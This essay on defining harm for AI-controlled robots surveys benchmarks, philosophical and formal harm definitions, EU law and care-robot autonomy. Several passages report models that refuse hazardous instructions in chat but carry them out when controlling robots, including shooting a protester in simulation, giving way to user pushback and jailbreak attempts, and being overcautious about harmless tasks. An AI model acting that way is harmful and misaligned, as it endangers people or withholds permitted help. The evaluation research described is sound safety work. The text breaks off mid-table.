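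*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. In a widely used program for connecting a model to a robot, each call to the model returns one motion towards the user's goal. The program never prompts the model to judge whether the robot should pursue the goal at all. The paper proposes adding that question to the loop before the arm moves, much like a check against a constitution. Models answer the question well in isolation, so this should help a good deal, though it would also cause some false alarms.

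The gap between answering and acting varies by model. *SayDo* (2026) describes 11,480 runs that kept each task the same and varied how directly the model controlled a robot. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, went along with hazardous instructions far more often when they controlled the robot than when asked what a robot should do. They had usually flagged the hazard first. Three closed models from leading companies did not show this pattern, but some gave way after a single reassurance from the user, and others were overcautious about harmless tasks.

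Some failures have more to do with perception than with values. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures and warn that the rates do not carry over to real homes.

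All these tests concern unjustified harm. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) came closer to testing whether a model can judge when harm is justified. It put five models in control of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. In one scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. In another, a protester blocked the entrance, and GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued with the delivery.

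The first case is debatable, because the First Law's two duties conflict there. The second is a terrible decision. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, which is reassuring, but they also would have shot no one if they had a fixed habit of leaving guns alone and weighed nothing.

### Carrying it out on a real robot

The main test on hardware is RoboHarm, which the evaluation group Robocurve launched in September 2026. Its first round gave three models 100 trials each on a two-armed tabletop robot, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026). The five instructions included putting a can of compressed air on a stove, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. GPT-6 Astra refused twice and completed the task in 60 trials. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times. MolmoAct2, an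 open vision-language-action model, never refused but completed the task in only six trials.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extends this to seven models in simulation and six of them in 864 trials on the real robot. Two of the models had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text. On the real robot, with only the interface changed, they refused none in 201 trials.

The doll task has attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and a model that recognised it as a doll might reasonably go ahead. The stove and toaster tasks are better tests because the danger is real. *Inspect Robots* (2026) covers six models and four of the RoboHarm instructions. It reports that no model refused any task except the doll more than 5% of the time, although the other tasks could have started a fire in a room with people in it.

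For now, the robots' clumsiness partly protects people. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that general models can control real arms but are not yet precise or efficient enough to finish tasks within a practical number of moves. Performance on its six tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, so this protection may not last.

A robot that becomes more skilled without learning to judge harm can do more harm. When Chang and colleagues trained a VLA called π0.5 on harmless demonstrations so that it could do the tasks in their scenes, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. The training had made it better at following instructions, and VLAs have almost no way to refuse them.

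Real robots have shown some safe behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues demonstrated one that rejected instructions that broke its constitution. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the accompanying reasoning model is better than earlier ones at detecting a person nearby, and halts the robot until the area is clear. Google DeepMind also released a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands from the action model and whether it asks a human for help.

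A robot can refuse or halt without dexterity, but acting safely is harder. In one of Chang and colleagues' simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra planned to close the microwave while keeping clear of the cat, but hit the cat. No robot in the hardware tests above prevented an injury by moving, as Winfield's robot A did when it turned H away from the hole.

### Whether agreement with people is enough

A model can agree with human raters without understanding harm, for example by memorising past examples. One reply is that the law need not require understanding if the robot behaves well. Another is that the ASIMOV pictures were new, so memory alone would not have helped much.

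Both replies are reasonable, but the results from models controlling a robot strengthen the objection. We would expect a person who knew why medicine near a baby is dangerous to remember it while holding the bottle, although people often leave medicine within reach of children, which is why safety guides list the hazard. The tests show that a model's answers do not reliably predict its actions. This is a more serious problem for the law than the philosophical one, because an inspector who only questioned robots would pass some that go on to do harm.

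Raters also disagree with one another. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as desirable is subjective and depends on the context, which is why they took votes. They expect different legal systems and cultures to need different rules, so they don't propose a universal constitution. This works well for differences between countries, but it doesn't help when a woman and her daughter disagree about a walk.

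Chang and colleagues' three annotators agreed on whether each of the 376 combinations of scene and instruction was harmful. That agreement is useful for scoring the test, but it means the test contains no hard cases.

Language models may also learn prejudices from the text people write. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Andrew Hundt and colleagues, examined language models in tasks such as deciding how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home. It also cites earlier work in which a robotics algorithm identified Black people as "human" less often than people of other races. A robot with that fault could obey the First Law toward everyone it identified as human and still fail to protect other people the law covers.

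Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the harmful tasks in the study were based partly on FBI reports about people who use technology to stalk and abuse others. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model tested was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Hundt and colleagues called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. The models they tested are now more than two years old. Newer ones may well do better, but the 2026 benchmarks described here provide little evidence either way because they concentrate on fires, knives and poisons.

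Answers can also shift with the wording. Chang and colleagues rewrote each instruction three ways, for instance by replacing "baby" with a vague description or by adding an everyday reason for the request. On average, the rewrites changed the answers little. When the description became vague, the three strongest models still refused at least 92% of the instructions they had refused before, but GPT-6 Luna still refused only 36% and Kimi K3 only 17%. Sensitivity to wording therefore seems to be a weakness that better models can overcome. Pressure from the user may be harder to fix. In the *SayDo* runs, models abandoned their refusals when users pushed back about twice as often in the robot simulator as in chat.

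A hostile user can sometimes get around a model's safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attempts on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark the company released in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That result is impressive, though Google made both the model and the test.

### The limits of the 2010s

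Robots in the 2010s needed people to describe the world to them. Models have since removed most of that work. They recognise a lit burner, a toddler or a bottle of medicine in an ordinary camera image, and link them to dangers that no designer entered. They can also choose responses that nobody listed in advance for that situation, such as turning off the stove before leaving the kitchen.

Tolmeijer and colleagues complained in 2020 about a lack of benchmarks. That gap has largely been filled for obvious household hazards, but it remains for cases where avoiding harm requires giving up something valuable.

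Newer robots are worse in one respect, because nobody can prove that a large neural network follows its priorities, as Dennis and colleagues could for a consequence engine. A constitution doesn't provide this proof, since it only states what the model is supposed to do. A manufacturer can only test the robot many times and report how often it went wrong.

People also still choose the values that the models apply. Designers used to enter danger scores, and now raters vote and companies write constitutions. A current model could probably discuss the woman on the hill path sensibly, including what she would lose by staying at home. But the benchmarks contain no scene like hers, where people who agree about the ice, her balance and her bones may still disagree about whether letting her go would harm her.

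## Whether harm can be defined precisely enough

Disagreements like the one about the hill path can arise because people compare the walk with different alternatives or value its outcomes differently. A precise legal definition of harm might settle them. Philosophers have proposed many definitions, and in 2022 two groups of researchers published formal ones that a computer could apply, at least in simple cases.

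### Better off without it

The most prominent definition is the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. If a robot drops a pan on a man's foot and breaks his toe, it harms him because his toe would otherwise be intact. The account also explains how locking a door can harm someone without injuring them.

Applying the account requires working out what would have happened without the event. Like most philosophers, Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, did this by imagining the course of events most like the real one except that the event never occurs. He was defending the account against two Batman cases from the philosopher Ben Bradley.

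In the first, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman has apparently harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. If a law did not distinguish harming from failing to benefit, a robot's duty not to harm people would become a duty to give them anything that would please them.

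In the second example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Batman would have died even without the heart attack, so on this account the heart attack did not harm him. That is hard to believe, since it killed him.

A third difficulty is that the account concerns events, and it is unclear whether failing to act is an event. If it is not, a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has not harmed her. If it is, the lifeguard has harmed her, but so has everyone else who could have swum out, including people with no duty to do so. The second half of Asimov's First Law, on harm through inaction, depends on which failures to act count as harm.

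Hanna accepted the surprising verdict that Batman harms Robin, though only slightly, by changing his mind about the golf clubs. He argued that the Joker harms Robin by depriving him of a benefit, and does so only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. Hanna thought people resist this because they are more willing to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong. Anyone who still finds the harm too trivial could set a minimum loss that counts as harm.

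Hanna denied that the account turns every failure to benefit someone into a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might never have thought of the idea, and Robin would still have no car. Hanna added that it isn't obvious that things that don't happen are events. This keeps the account from implying that everyone on the beach caused harm, but it may also imply that the lifeguard caused none.

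In the heart attack case, he distinguished *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect, from overall harm. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. The heart attack likewise harmed Batman in one respect but not overall, since he was about to die anyway.

This reply is less convincing for a case by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which a man, Knight, chokes a philosopher, Phil. Knight has been to anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. On the original account, the choking benefits Phil overall. Hanna therefore added a rule for free acts, which compares the choking with what would have happened if Knight had not freely done anything of the same type. The type is determined by Knight's most basic intention, which was to hurt Phil. If Knight had not tried to hurt him at all, Phil would have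 been fine, so the choking counts as harm under this rule.

Hanna's rule is hard to apply to robots because it assumes that the agent has intentions and could have done otherwise. If a robot has no free will, its actions would fall under the original account, as earthquakes do. A company could then make its robot's rough handling count as a benefit by programming even rougher handling as the robot's second choice. Hanna's rule would still apply to the company's staff, because they program the robot freely.

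### Dropping the word, or replacing the account

According to de Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, Bradley thought the counterfactual account was the most plausible one available but fatally flawed. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted philosophers to abandon the concept and use less problematic ones instead. A legislature could take his advice by leaving "harm" out of a law and naming the things it wants to protect.

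Other philosophers have kept the word and changed the account:

- On the *temporal account*, a person suffers harm if she ends up worse off than she was before. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a mother who gives her recovering son a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before, but she has plainly harmed him. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, notes that few philosophers take the temporal account seriously because of such cases, but she defends a version combined with the idea that being badly off is itself a harm. *What it means for an event to harm* also defends comparison with the past.
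- On the *causal account*, an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state. If that means a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, then killing someone painlessly does not harm her.
- On Daniel Immerman's *worse than nothing account*, people harm someone if they leave her worse off than if they had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this fails when someone does several things at once. It would also be awkward for a robot halfway through lifting a patient, since doing nothing might mean dropping her.
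- Norcross holds that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative the conversation makes relevant, so that no act harms anyone in itself. *Some acts really harm* defends the standard account against him.

Johansson and Risberg themselves propose that harming someone means adversely affecting her wellbeing. This definition gives sensible results in all their cases, but they do not analyse what "adversely affecting" means. People can rely on their grasp of the phrase, but an engineer would still have to define it for a machine.

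These disputes all concern unusual cases. According to *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), from the London School of Economics (LSE), LSE doctoral student Adam Wingårdh argues that counterfactual accounts get most ordinary cases wrong too, because there is usually no truth about whether the victim would otherwise have been better off. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a man down and breaks his wrist. If it had missed him, he might have gone on to a pleasant lunch or stepped in front of a bus. If nothing settles which would have happened, it isn't true that he would have been better off, so on a counterfactual account the broken wrist does not count as harm.

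Pitcovski and Peet (2022) had raised a related problem in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*. They argued that if physical processes involve real chance, the usual treatment of counterfactuals makes the value of any event extremely indeterminate, from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

The objection is serious for philosophers who want to know what harm is, but less so for legislators, who can use probabilities. The man would very probably have been better off without the collision, and a law could treat that as enough. The law's concept of harm would then be slightly different, closer to damaging people's prospects than to making them worse off than they would have been.

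### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula based on probabilities. They started with a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated, and two treatments:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway.
- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

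Treatment 1 has a survival rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as Treatment 2. A program that compared only survival rates could not choose between them. Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

To calculate how often Treatment 2 does so, they assumed that three hidden traits determine each patient's fate. Half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. The traits are independent, so an allergic patient is as likely to be robust as anyone else. The share of patients who are both robust and allergic is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and these are the patients Treatment 2 kills who would otherwise have lived. For every 100 patients:

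| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived anyway, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died, but the treatment saves them | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died anyway, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived, but the treatment kills them | 0 | 10 |

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption of independence. If every allergic patient were frail, Treatment 2 would kill nobody who would have lived without it. If every allergic patient were robust, the figure would be 0.2. A clinical trial would show 80% survival in all three cases and could not distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that outcome data alone cannot determine which case is true. A robot would also need a model of what causes what, and the accuracy of its harm estimates would depend on that model.

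The formula compares an action *a* with a *default action* *ā*, such as giving no treatment. In a situation *x*, if the action led to outcome *y*, the harm it caused is

*h* = Σ *P*(*y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

*U* measures how good a result is for the person. *h* is how much better off she would have been, on average, under the default action. Each outcome *y′* that the default action might have produced is weighted by its probability, given everything that actually happened, and counts as zero if it would not have left her better off. Before acting, a machine can average *h* over the outcomes it expects.

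Counting zero harm for patients who benefit stops their benefits from cancelling harms to others. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, because each treatment raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

To make a machine prefer Treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm again, multiplied by a weight λ that they call *harm aversion*:

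*V* = *U* − λ*h*

A machine that maximises the expected value of *V* accepts one unit of extra harm only in return for more than 1 + λ units of extra benefit. The two treatments score equally when λ is zero, but with any positive λ the machine chooses Treatment 1, which scores 0.8, over the other, which scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

If Treatment 2 is the only one available, a machine whose weight λ is above 3 would withhold it, because giving no treatment would score higher, at 0.5. As a result, 30 more patients in every 100 would die than if the machine had given the treatment. Mathematics cannot determine whether the machine would be right to withhold it.

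In a more realistic test, Richens and colleagues used a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day with no harm aversion and 17.3 with harm aversion (λ) set to 100. Lowering the dose could reduce expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Another example shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. An AI assistant managing a woman's investment can multiply it by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel it. A risk-averse assistant never makes the clever trade, and if it is averse enough, it cancels the investment to avoid losses that it would not have caused. A harm-averse assistant never cancels; it makes the clever trade if λ is high enough and gambles on multiplying the investment by 20 if λ is low. By the same reasoning, a care robot that minimised risk might lock the front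 door, while a harm-averse one would also consider the harm that locking it would do to the woman it looks after.

Richens and colleagues also proved a theorem about machines that score only actions and outcomes, without comparing them with what would have happened otherwise. Under mild assumptions, for any such scoring method, some change in the environment would make the machine choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. This includes scoring learned from human feedback, which some robots use. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is, so it is a reason to test learned judgement in new settings rather than proof that it will fail.

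The default action also determines when an omission or a failure to benefit someone counts as harm. Someone with no duty to give Bob golf clubs does not harm him by keeping them, because the default is not giving them, but a shop assistant who keeps clubs Bob has paid for does harm him, because the default is handing them over. A doctor who fails to give a treatment that guidelines require harms the patient, while a passer-by who does nothing does not. The formula gives the intuitive answer in these cases because whoever uses it has already decided what people owe each other.

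A person also has to decide whether to measure an act's *direct* harm or its *total* harm when the act preempts another harm. In one case from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes one dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking two. In another, someone shoots Bob painlessly because a torturer is about to kill him slowly. The cases have the same causal structure, but most people think the first thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues get both judgments by measuring direct harm in the first case, which ignores the act's effect on the other criminal, and total harm in the second.

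### Three conditions and a crash

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a different definition, partly because they expected regulators of autonomous systems to need one. They give every outcome a value for the person, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In place of a default action they use a *default utility*, which is a level of wellbeing to compare the outcome with. The definition has three conditions:

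1. The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
3. The alternative would not really have left the person worse off than she is.

An action that meets the first two conditions harms the person, and one that meets all three *strictly* harms her.

The second condition uses Joseph Halpern's earlier test for causes. Under this test, an action causes an outcome if changing the action changes the outcome, where other facts may be held as they actually were. In the heart attack case, the cannonball did not kill Batman. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The heart attack harmed him as long as the default is that he is alive.

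Under the first condition, Batman did not harm Robin in the golf clubs example, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs and the default is therefore not having them. If Robin were Batman's caddie and received new clubs every season, the default would be having them, and the verdict would change. Beckers and colleagues similarly suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

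Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely. Being unhurt, which is the default, is worth 1 to Bob, the fence injury 0.5 and the worse injury 0.

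If the manufacturer gave the car only two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing, the first condition holds because 0.5 is below 1. The second condition is tested by holding fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary one. If the car then does not hit the fence either, Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. The third condition fails because doing nothing would in fact have led to the worse crash. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

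Bob replies that the car should have alerted him. He says he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without getting hurt. Adding that option to the model changes the verdict:

| Condition | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with alerting Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Worse than the default? | Yes, 0.5 against 1 | Yes, 0.5 against 1 |
| 2. Caused this outcome rather than a better one? | Yes, with the other crash ruled out | Yes |
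| 3. Alternative no worse in reality? | No, Bob would have been at 0 | Yes, Bob would have been at 1 |
| Verdict | Harm | Strict harm |

The crash and the injury are the same in both columns. The verdict depends on whether alerting Bob belongs on the list of options and whether he could really have swerved. Beckers and colleagues do not claim to settle these questions, but their definition identifies exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, which a court could then investigate. However, if the manufacturer wrote the list, it could avoid a finding of strict harm by leaving out whatever its car was not built to do.

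### Default actions against default outcomes

Beckers and colleagues objected to Richens and colleagues' use of a default action as the baseline for measuring harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. The obvious default action is to prescribe the standard medicine, so the formula compares the doctor's action with itself and gives zero harm, although the doctor has clearly harmed the patient.

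Richens and colleagues replied that the default is only a baseline and need not be the approved or usual action. If the question is whether the medicine hurt the patient, the right baseline is no medicine, and the harm compared with that baseline is greater than zero.

They also offered a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. Halpern's test allows us to assume that the first sniper would still not have fired if the officer had swum out. The soldier would then have lived, so under the test the officer harmed him, even though the soldier would actually have died whatever the officer did.

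The reply about baselines is sound, but the choice of baseline then strongly affects what counts as harm. A robot company that could choose the baseline would pick its own standard procedure and report that its robots never harm anyone who receives it. A default outcome is harder to abuse because it depends on what the person could expect, not on what the robot usually does. However, using it can mean blaming a robot for not attempting a hopeless rescue.

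Neither definition is easy to use in a home. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that checking for harm becomes intractable in large models, though they expect practical cases to involve few variables. Richens and colleagues' formula handles continuous quantities such as drug doses, but it requires a causal model of how each action would affect the person.

### What the formulas leave open

A law could adopt either definition word for word and still not tell the robot what to do about the hill path. Suppose a safe walk is worth 1 to the woman, a broken hip 0, and a morning indoors 0.9. The chance of a fall is 2%, and the default is letting her go. If the robot locks the door, Richens and colleagues' formula gives the following expected harm and benefit, with a second column for a daughter who thinks a morning indoors costs her mother almost nothing:

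| | The woman's values | Her daughter's values |
|---|---|---|
| A morning indoors | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Expected harm of locking the door | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| Expected benefit of locking the door | 0.018 | 0.020 |

The harm of locking the door is the 98% chance of a safe walk multiplied by what the woman loses by missing it. The benefit is the 2% chance of a fall multiplied by what she gains by avoiding it. By the woman's values, locking the door does more than five times as much harm as good. By her daughter's values, it does about twice as much good as harm, so the robot should lock the door unless λ is above about 1.

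Changing the baseline has a similar effect. If the default is keeping residents indoors, as it might be in a strict nursing home, locking the door causes no harm. Letting her go then has an expected harm of 0.018 by her own values. The list of options matters too. If the robot could walk with her and reduce the chance of a fall to 0.5%, doing so would have a higher expected value than opening or locking the door, by both sets of values. Nobody would discover this if the designer had listed only those two options.

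Somebody therefore has to set the baseline, the values and the list of options. Winfield's team did this for robots in the 2010s when it assigned danger scores, and a contact limit is a value judgement that a committee has already made.

The choice of baseline is the one most suited to legislation, because it concerns what people may expect from one another. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The patient's family compares the death with what would have happened under a doctor's care, while the hospital wants to compare it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. Medical evidence cannot show which comparison is right. *Compensating beneficiaries* argues that decisions about compensation must sometimes rest on what people ought to have done,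 not on guesses about what they would have done. A legislature could apply that idea by making the conduct of a competent human carer the baseline for judging a care robot.

Legislators cannot set the values in the same way, because one woman in her eighties may care deeply about her walks while another is happy to stay in. But they could decide whose values count. Beckers and colleagues usually apply the affected person's own values, with some exceptions. For example, they allow a parent's values to determine whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child. A law could require a robot to use a competent adult's own values, which would rule out the second column of the table. It could also require manufacturers to consider certain options, such as warning the person or calling for help, so that a short list of options could not be used to excuse the robot.

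### The AI Act's vocabulary

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Beckers and colleagues pointed out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. The Commission reported that stakeholders had asked for a definition of "harm", but the final Act does not include one, even though its *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

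The Act does list the outcomes it treats as serious. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
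- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on this definition in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance applies only to high-risk systems, not to the separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to simplify implementation of the AI rules.

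The legislators came close to what Bradley recommended by listing protected interests, though two of the four items still contain the word "harm". The list specifies which kinds of loss count, and "serious" sets a rough threshold, but the list provides no baseline for measuring a loss. Suppose the reporting duty applied to a care robot that broke a woman's arm while catching her from a fall that would have broken her hip. If the broken arm counts as serious, the robot's action led to serious harm to her health, and the provider would seemingly have to report it.

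That is reasonable for a reporting duty, since an unnecessary report is a small burden and an official can look into what would have happened otherwise. The same words would work badly as a command to the robot, because they would forbid the catch. They would also be a poor test for compensation, for which EU product liability law has its own definition of damage. If the robot had locked the woman indoors for a year without damaging her health, the provider would have to report this only if locking her in infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

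## Harms that physical limits do not capture

A care robot could spend a year keeping a woman from walking on a hill and never exceed a limit on contact force. It could lock the door, put her walking shoes out of reach, or warn her about ice every morning until she gave up. For measurable limits to be enough, lawmakers need some way to deal with harms like this, and with distress, unhealthy attachment to a machine, and injuries that a robot could have prevented.

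### A robot that prevents every fall

Sorell argued in *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* (Robohub, 2017) that a law like Asimov's suits a care robot whose main job is to keep an older person safe. But people often use assistive technology to help an older person keep making her own choices for longer, like any other competent adult. A robot with that purpose has to let her take risks, including risks to her own body.

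Falling is an everyday hazard after the age of 65. Sorell argued that someone who knows this can rationally prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to being heavily monitored and protected from all danger. If she has that preference, a robot that prevents every fall imposes the life she rejected. It wrongs her even if she never gets hurt, and even if the walk it stopped her from taking was a bad idea, because the decision was hers.

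The best argument for a more protective robot is that people misjudge their own frailty. Someone may expect a bruise when a broken hip is more likely. That is a good reason for the robot to warn them, but not to stop them once they know the risk.

Sorell added a condition, that others should respect a competent adult's decision as long as "only minor injury results". This is hard to apply because the robot has to act before the walk, when nobody knows the result. It may also be too strict. A broken hip is not a minor injury for a woman in her eighties and often ends her independence, so on a strict reading a robot could stop the walk that Sorell used as his example. The ethicists behind MedEthEx accepted that a competent patient may refuse an antibiotic even if he will probably die without it. By the same reasoning, the woman should not need a robot's permission to climb a hill. A better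 version of the condition would drop the limit on injury and require only that she is competent and that the walk does not endanger anyone else.

He also seems to have thought that respect rules out informing other people. This is demanding, since many families would want at least a message. But a woman who knows that every walk will lead to a worried phone call may stop going for walks. Physical limits do not address this harm, because a robot can comply with them whether or not it sends the message.

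### Whether a recorded instruction could replace judgement

She could settle much of this herself by recording an instruction for the robot, such as to let her go out alone, warn her once if the path is icy, and call her daughter only if she is two hours late. The robot could follow it using a weather forecast and a clock. Patients do something similar when they write advance directives about medical treatment. A law could require makers to offer such settings, so that the robot would act on her values instead of the designer's or her daughter's.

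An instruction can specify the threshold, the baseline and the values, which were the hardest parts of the hill-path case. Its scope is harder to specify. If she recorded the instruction in June, she may not have meant it to cover a gale in January. She can add conditions, but she can't foresee every situation any better than the robot's designers could.

The larger difficulty is judging her state of mind on the day. An infection can leave an older person suddenly confused, and she might set out for a house she sold thirty years ago. Under her instruction, the robot would still let her go. It has to notice that she is confused to know that the instruction no longer applies. In MedEthEx, the person entering the scores made that judgement.

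The law in England and Wales helps a little, because the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions and forbids treating her as incapable merely because a decision is unwise. A robot could apply that presumption without judging anything. But people can rebut it by showing that an impairment of her mind or brain prevents her from understanding, retaining or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating a decision. Carers usually find this out by talking to her. Current AI models can hold that conversation, though a model that has talked with her for a month may miss signs that her daughter would notice immediately.

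False alarms matter here, as they do for a kitchen robot's hazard checks. If she goes out on 300 mornings a year, a check that wrongly flags 5% of them will raise 15 false alarms. A robot that locks the door at each one wrongly keeps her inside 15 times a year, while a robot that only asks where she is going delays her by a few seconds each time. A mediocre check with a mild response may therefore be better than an accurate one that controls the lock.

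A person should also check that the instruction is really hers, as witnesses do for wills, since a daughter could write it or pressure her into it. The instruction then removes most of the ethical judgement from the robot's job, but the robot still has to recognise when something is wrong.

### Stress from working with machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation addresses one harm that involves no force, psychological stress. Under its ergonomics requirement, makers must minimise the "discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress" that operators face. Its requirement on moving parts also mentions psychological stress, and makers must adapt their precautions to whether people interact with the machine or only share a space with it.

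The Regulation gives makers more guidance on reducing stress than on measuring it. They should avoid machine-set work paces and monitoring tasks that need long concentration, and allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour should also communicate what it is going to do in a way its operators can understand. A maker can estimate the severity and probability of stress as it would those of a crushed finger, but the Regulation sets no acceptable level of stress, and the Mainz map of pain thresholds has no equivalent for fear.

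Researchers have tried to measure the strain of working beside robot arms. They typically combine questionnaires with bodily signs such as heart rate and sweating, and vary the arm's speed, its distance from the person and whether it gives a warning before it moves. Such results could support a numerical limit. If fast approaches reliably alarm people, a standards body can cap the approach speed, and the robot can comply without being able to recognise alarm.

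Measurements of stress, such as heart rate, are harder to interpret than a pain threshold. Effort and excitement also raise heart rate, and an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a year on a production line affects a worker. Some of a worker's stress may come from fear of being replaced by the robot, and slowing the robot's arm would not remove that fear. A committee would again have to decide how much distress a robot may cause, and to how many people.

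Legislators wrote these requirements mainly for workplaces. They suit a robot arm that frightens workers much better than a companion robot whose owner becomes too attached to it, because the owner may feel no stress until the robot breaks down.

### China's plan for a humanoid ethics standard

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants to regulate that sort of attachment. On 2 December 2026 it announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. Zhou and Zhang (2026) reported in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that humanoids are moving quickly into home care, elderly care and childcare without uniform, binding ethical rules. The ministry regards "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" as a threat to dignity, according to Stan (2026) in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*.

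The plan is at an early legal stage and does not yet bind anyone. The ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December on the project to write the standard, not on a finished text, although The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) calls the plan draft rules. The project is one of nine for humanoids; others cover electrical and mechanical safety. Each has an 18-month drafting cycle, according to the news summary AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), so a finished text might appear around mid-2028. Once in force, a mandatory national standard would bind manufacturers, unlike ISO's voluntary standards.

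The announced provisions differ in how much a machine or an inspector could check:

| Provision | What a machine or inspector can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
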